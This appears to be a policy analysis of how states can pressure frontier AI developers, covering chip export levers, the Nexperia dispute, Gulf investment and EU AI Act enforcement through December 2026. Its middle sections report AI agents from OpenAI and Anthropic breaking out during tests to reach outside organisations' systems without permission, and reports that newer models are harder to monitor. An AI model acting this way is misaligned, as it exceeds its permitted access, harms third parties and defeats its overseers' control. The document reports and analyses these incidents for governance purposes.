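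The Dutch lever is the slowest because a new machine takes months to install, and the chips it prints take months more to reach a data centre. The Dutch government could act faster by also stopping ASML's engineers from servicing machines abroad. But to hurt American AI developers, it would have to cut off servicing mainly in Taiwan and South Korea, where TSMC, SK Hynix and Samsung run most of the machines. Washington could then stop ASML's San Diego subsidiary from supplying the machines' light sources.

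These levers are also poorly suited to safety demands. ASML sells to TSMC, which makes chips for Nvidia, which sells them to cloud companies, which rent them to Anthropic. A Dutch licence condition about testing models would have to remain binding through all those sales. The United States can apply its export controls to foreign products made with American technology, as it did with Huawei's chips, but EU export law has no equivalent rule. Withholding machines could make developers train less, which people who think frontier AI is moving too fast would count as a safety gain. But it would not make anyone test more carefully.

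Taiwan has tried using chips as diplomatic leverage. In September 2025 it announced that exporters would need approval to send 47 kinds of chips to South Africa, which had told Taiwan to move its representative office out of Pretoria. Taiwan suspended the plan within days, after South Africa asked for talks. South Africa cannot retaliate against Taiwan in the way the United States could.

The states whose inputs give them the most leverage are moving closer to the United States. South Korea belongs to Pax Silica, the American-led supply chain pact. The Netherlands joined in June 2026, and Taiwan endorsed the pact's principles. According to the Stanford memo, a state may be able to use such leverage only once, because its customers will then look for other suppliers.

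### Nexperia and the unused instrument

The Dutch government learned that such a dispute can backfire when it intervened in Nexperia, a Nijmegen chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. Nexperia makes simple parts, such as diodes and transistors, that cost a few cents each. On 30 September 2025 the economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked a 1952 law for the first time to stop the company from moving technology and production out of Europe. A Dutch court suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive.

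On 4 October China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which packaged about 70% of the chips the company made in Europe. Carmakers held only small stocks of the parts. By the end of the month Honda had halted a factory in Mexico, and European manufacturers warned that they would have to stop production. China began allowing exports again after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed a trade truce, and Karremans suspended the order on 19 November, after 50 days.

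The Netherlands had the company's headquarters, a court and a law that let it overrule the company, and it acted to protect Europe's supply of chips. China controlled only a low-cost packaging step, but that was enough to reduce the supply for several weeks. The United States controls many more such steps, which it could use to retaliate against a government that withheld AI inputs from it.

The EU can respond to economic coercion of this kind under its Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023. The law allows tariffs, limits on trade in services, exclusion from public contracts, and restrictions on investment or intellectual property. At least 15 of the 27 member governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, must first agree that coercion has occurred. The EU has never used the instrument. It came closest in January 2026, when Trump threatened tariffs on eight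 European countries over Greenland and President Macron called for its use. Trump withdrew the threat within days, but financial markets had also fallen, so it is unclear how much the possibility of using the instrument contributed.

The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument would not have helped in June. It covers attempts to force the EU or a member state to change a policy, and the order against Anthropic contained no demand on Europe. The procedure is also slow. The Commission may take four months to examine a case and governments another eight to ten weeks to vote, whereas the shutdown lasted 18 days. The instrument would fit better if Washington threatened to cut off models unless the EU stopped enforcing the AI Act. Protecting Europe's power to make safety rules in this way may be its most useful role for AI.

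### Gulf money and foreign data centres

Gulf states have tried to buy a position in frontier AI. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, has invested in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic. OpenAI and its partners are building a data centre complex in Abu Dhabi.

Investors can influence a developer directly. In July 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff in a message published by WIRED that the company would seek investment from the Gulf. He acknowledged that the prospect of further investment could give these investors soft power and make their later requests harder to refuse. An investor could use that power to ask for better security or outside testing, though none is publicly known to have done so. Investors who want a return also have reason to prefer early releases.

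The US government also decides whether the Gulf gets the chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department let the Emirati company G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain each buy up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips if they met strict security and reporting rules, so the home state imposed safety conditions on the hosts.

A host state can inspect data centres on its soil. Richardson and colleagues note earlier proposals to have data centre operators enforce government rules on AI companies. A host could adopt this idea by requiring local operators to report large training runs or prove that they protect model weights. The requirement would cover only what happens in that country, and each new site that stores weights is another place they could be stolen from. Developers can also go elsewhere. OpenAI shelved its planned British data centre project in 2026, according to Meinhardt and colleagues.

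### Bargaining together

After the June shutdown, Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed that the EU pool computing capacity with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. *Programmable Sovereignty* (García-Herrero and Dutta, 2026) proposes "coordinated specialization" among countries that depend on the United States, China or both. The Stanford memo discusses a "third stack" of open-source models and varied hardware. Its members would agree on common purchasing standards so that they could bargain as one large customer.

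How much pooling helps depends on the aim. Suppose again that each country provides 3% of a developer's revenue and that a safety rule would cost the developer 5%. One country cannot impose the rule. Two together put 6% at stake, which is barely enough, and ten put 30% at stake. Joint action could therefore win the costly changes to training and release that no host state has obtained alone. It would do much less against an order from Washington, which the developer has to obey.

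Each country also has a reason to let others take the risk. If the developer trains one model for the whole world, a country outside the coalition gets the safer model without risking its own supply. Washington can encourage defection by offering early access to governments that stay out, and according to the Stanford memo, it is likely to prefer separate deals that prevent an alternative from forming. A coalition of ten could lose several members because enough revenue would still be at stake, but a coalition of two would fail if either left.

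The members would also have to agree on what to ask for. The Stanford memo describes a possible bargain in which the United States would guarantee other countries access to frontier models in return for safety and security commitments. Those commitments would bind the countries receiving access, not the American developers. The memo also warns that commitments about catastrophic risk have little appeal in countries more worried about jobs and growth. A coalition formed to secure access could easily give up safety demands in exchange.

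The EU has an advantage over these proposed coalitions because its members already share one market and one AI law. A member government that does not want to confront an American developer cannot exempt its territory from the rules on general-purpose models, and the Commission can enforce them without a new vote of all 27 governments.

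## Europe uses its enforcement powers, August to December 2026

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act against makers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. These firms had had duties under the Act for a year, but the AI Office could only ask them to comply. Now it can inspect their models and compel them to make changes, whereas British inspectors could examine Huawei's products but not compel the company to change them. The AI Office's powers cover any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

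### Duties and powers

Every maker of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of harm on a large scale. The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, about thirty times what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. Under Article 55, the makers of such models must:

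- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks;
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and the computers it runs on.

The risks include threats to fundamental rights and those listed in the EU's code of practice, such as cyberattacks and loss of control (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Models that were on sale before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm bulletin WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

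Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, sets out the Commission's powers by article:

| Article | What the Commission may do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | It can fine a firm for a false, incomplete or misleading answer |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it | It can fine a firm that refuses |
| 93 | Order a firm to comply or reduce a risk; restrict, withdraw or recall a model | It usually holds a dialogue first, and can make the firm's own offers binding |
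| 101 | Impose a fine | At most 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The AI Office prefers to begin with informal talks, which it calls "technical compliance dialogues", and to use these powers if talks fail.

### What the largest fine would cost OpenAI

OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion, according to press reports. The Act bases fines on turnover in the previous financial year, so the Commission could fine OpenAI at most 3% of that, or about $390 million, in 2026. A fine in 2027 would depend on 2026 revenue, which is likely to be much higher. The €15 million ceiling applies only to firms with a turnover below €500 million. The 7% ceiling that Reuters reported in *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (Dunya News, 2026) applies to practices the Act prohibits outright, such as unfair social scoring.

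OpenAI doesn't publish its EU revenue. Google's parent, Alphabet, earned 29% of its 2024 revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, so one fifth is a reasonable guess for OpenAI in the EU alone. On that guess, OpenAI earned $2.6 billion there in 2025, and the largest fine would equal 15% of that.

A safety measure that cost OpenAI 5% of its worldwide revenue would come to $650 million a year. If OpenAI expected only a single fine, paying it would be cheaper than complying. The threat of losing the European market is much stronger, because it puts $2.6 billion a year at risk. A recall is a weaker threat than losing the market, because it removes only one model and OpenAI could sell Europeans an older one.

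### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. They were titled "Simple request for information", and makers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, some of them Chinese, according to Borak (2026), *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

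Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen described the questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Only some developers of the most advanced models received these questions, while the copyright questions went to more than 30 firms.

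By then, OpenAI and Anthropic models had reached outside organisations' systems without permission during tests. Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that both companies told the Commission before they told the public. Virkkunen said that some developers got no request in August because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them. The Commission would not say whether OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests.

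In October the AI Office sent requests to both companies after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient (Euronews, 2026, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*). Virkkunen told the Act's Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, that the requests to the most advanced developers covered security, including whether they run models in environments the models cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

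In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to a Rapporteur article summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

### Who reads the answers

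According to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, the AI Office employed more than 140 people in the months before its powers began, including over 40 in its safety unit. Most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds. A Council of the EU working paper estimated that the office would need 53 more full-time staff for another new task, supervising certain AI systems.

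Britain's Huawei centre had about as many staff as the safety unit, all working on one company's products. The AI Office's staff cover a much wider field and depend heavily on what companies tell them. In an open letter, which Uuk also summarises, three campaign and research groups warned that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They urged the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, for instance on computing use and test results.

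The Office has also opened a channel through which employees of AI companies can confidentially report breaches, and it can consult the Scientific Panel. The European Commission called a special meeting of the panel on 9 October to discuss loss-of-control incidents, how well people can monitor models, and AI systems that improve themselves. According to Euronews, some experts there worried that many incidents go unreported. A larger staff would help the Office examine the incidents it knows about, but it would still rely on others to report the rest.

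### The threat of a recall

On 11 September, when a journalist asked about recent incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier replied that providers should "get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

The threat is fairly credible against one model, because European customers could switch to an older version or a competitor without great harm to the EU. It would be much less credible against OpenAI and Anthropic together, because many firms and public bodies have built their work around one or the other. The Commission also risked losing the chance to test both companies' strongest available models, which ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had only just begun to do.

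By then, OpenAI had filed an incident report, but Regnier would not say when it arrived. The date matters because Article 55 requires firms to report without undue delay. Regnier said that such reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures a company intends to take.

By early December the Commission had not recalled a model, ordered a change or fined a developer under these rules. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson saying that the Commission had so far only sent requests and was studying the replies. The powers have given the Commission information, some of it before the public had it. The companies' answers about changes in their security are confidential, so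 outsiders can't tell whether European pressure made their testing any safer.

### Does the Act reach a test in California?

The AI Act's duties apply to models that a firm places on the EU market, but the summer's incidents happened during testing. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the interview, also quotes an unnamed Commission official. The official said "We won't enforce in the testing phase" but argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. According to Euronews, the Commission compares such an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory. One of the summer's incidents had affected customers in the EU.

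*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), the most detailed study of a closely related question, predates the incidents. It examines whether the Act covers models that a developer uses only within the company. Pistillo, who works at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, leans towards the view that it usually does.

The argument against coverage starts from the difference between a model and a system. The model is the trained network, and the system is the model together with the software, tools and permissions that let it act. Article 2 covers a system once its maker sells it or "puts it into service", but it covers a general-purpose model only once its maker places it on the market. A company that uses its own model in-house has not sold it to anyone. Three other passages support this reading:

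- Article 3(63) leaves out of the definition of a general-purpose model those used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.
- Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service.
- Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a firm develops and uses solely for scientific research and development.

Pistillo argues that a general-purpose model can count as placed on the market, and so fall under the Act's duties, even if no customer has ever used it. On this argument, a developer puts a system into service when it gives its Dublin staff an internal coding agent, because the term includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union". The agent contains a general-purpose model, and under Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, a model counts as placed on the market once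 its maker builds it into its own system and puts that system into service.

Article 2 offers two other routes, both of which apply only to AI systems. It covers organisations that use an AI system in the EU, which could include a developer's European office. It also covers foreign firms whose systems produce output used in the EU, such as research results that an agent in California sends to staff in Paris.

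On this reading the exemptions are narrow. The exemption in Article 2(8) ends when a firm begins using a system, even if only its own staff have access. Article 2(6) covers only models whose "sole purpose" is scientific research, and Recital 25 treats research aimed at a product separately. Pistillo distinguishes the two kinds of research by analogy with the EU's chemicals law, under which scientific research means controlled work with less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product research can be done at the scale of a pilot plant. On that basis, training a small model with a deliberate flaw to study that flaw is science, while using a model to speed up the training of its successor is product development. Pistillo admits that the analogy has limits, since the physics laboratory CERN does pure science on a vast scale and pure research often ends up in products.

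Pistillo also objects that, under the narrow reading, the Act would cover a weak system that a company uses in-house but would not cover the company's most capable and dangerous models until they went on sale.

This is a good reason to amend the law but weaker evidence of what it now means. Pistillo's second step depends on a recital, which can help judges interpret an EU law but cannot override its articles. Recital 97 also exempts a developer's own model when its use is purely internal, is not essential to a product or service for others, and does not affect people's rights. A model that helps build the next commercial release is arguably essential to a product, so this exemption may be narrow. Whether it applies would depend on what the model did in the company.

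The wider reading also requires some connection with the EU, so a developer could avoid most of it by keeping its strongest model, and that model's output, out of its European offices.

Pistillo's reading might not cover the escapes either. If an agent broke out during a test before anyone had put it to work, Article 2(8) would exempt the test under both readings. The closest support for the Commission's virus theory is the rule about output used in the EU. But that rule covers systems, and Recital 22 refers to output that is "intended" for use there, while nobody intended the agents to escape.

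The Commission would have a stronger case if the model later went on sale in Europe. Developers of these models must manage systemic risk throughout the model's life, including development before release. Virkkunen told Reuters on 9 October that the law covers the entire life cycle. The Commission could then ask whether the company had properly assessed the risks of the model it now sells, without challenging the test itself. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument does not work for a model that never reaches the EU market.

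The EU's courts would make the final decision, probably after years of litigation. Italy's privacy fine against OpenAI was overturned on jurisdictional grounds, and a fine for the summer's incidents could be too.

### Models that never go on sale

A developer that keeps a model for its own staff earns nothing from it in Europe, so banning the model there would cost the developer nothing. It could still use the model to write code, run experiments and train a successor, and Europe would still be exposed to a theft of the weights or an escape like those of the summer.

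A gap between internal use and release is normal. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. For some models, the gap may become permanent. In November 2026 Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees of the two companies doubted that their strongest internal models were safe to release. Staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

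Strict European rules could make internal-only models more attractive if the duties begin when a model is sold. A developer that keeps a dangerous model off the market protects the public from misuse by customers, but also avoids having Europe inspect it. If the Commission ordered a recall, a developer could withdraw its model from the European market and keep using it in California.

The AI Office gets a limited view of internal use through the code of practice. Signatories must describe how they use a model to develop or test other models, and outline how they expect to develop it further over the next six months, including by using other AI. But they have to report this only for models they bring to the European market.

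California can apply its rules without a sale because the main American developers are based there. Its 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. The Commission could try to make the sale of a company's other products depend on how it handles an unreleased one, but its power to recall a model under Article 93 does not obviously extend that far.

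### The cryptography briefing

Discoveries made with an unreleased model can also affect other countries. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had informed the US government first. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected. Both plan to switch their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

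Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up the same switch. The US government also briefed Britain, whose cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Britain has no law that would have required the companies to tell it. It got its information from Washington, presumably because the two countries' intelligence agencies have worked together for decades.

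The companies had good reasons to tell only a few people at first. An attacker who learned the method could exploit the weaknesses long before hospitals and banks had replaced their software, and American agencies wrote many of the standards used around the world. But governments that are told early can start replacing software sooner, and in this case the developers and the US government decided who was told. The AI Act would probably not have given the Commission a right to be told, because the models were not on sale and a discovery made during a successful test is hard to describe as a serious incident.
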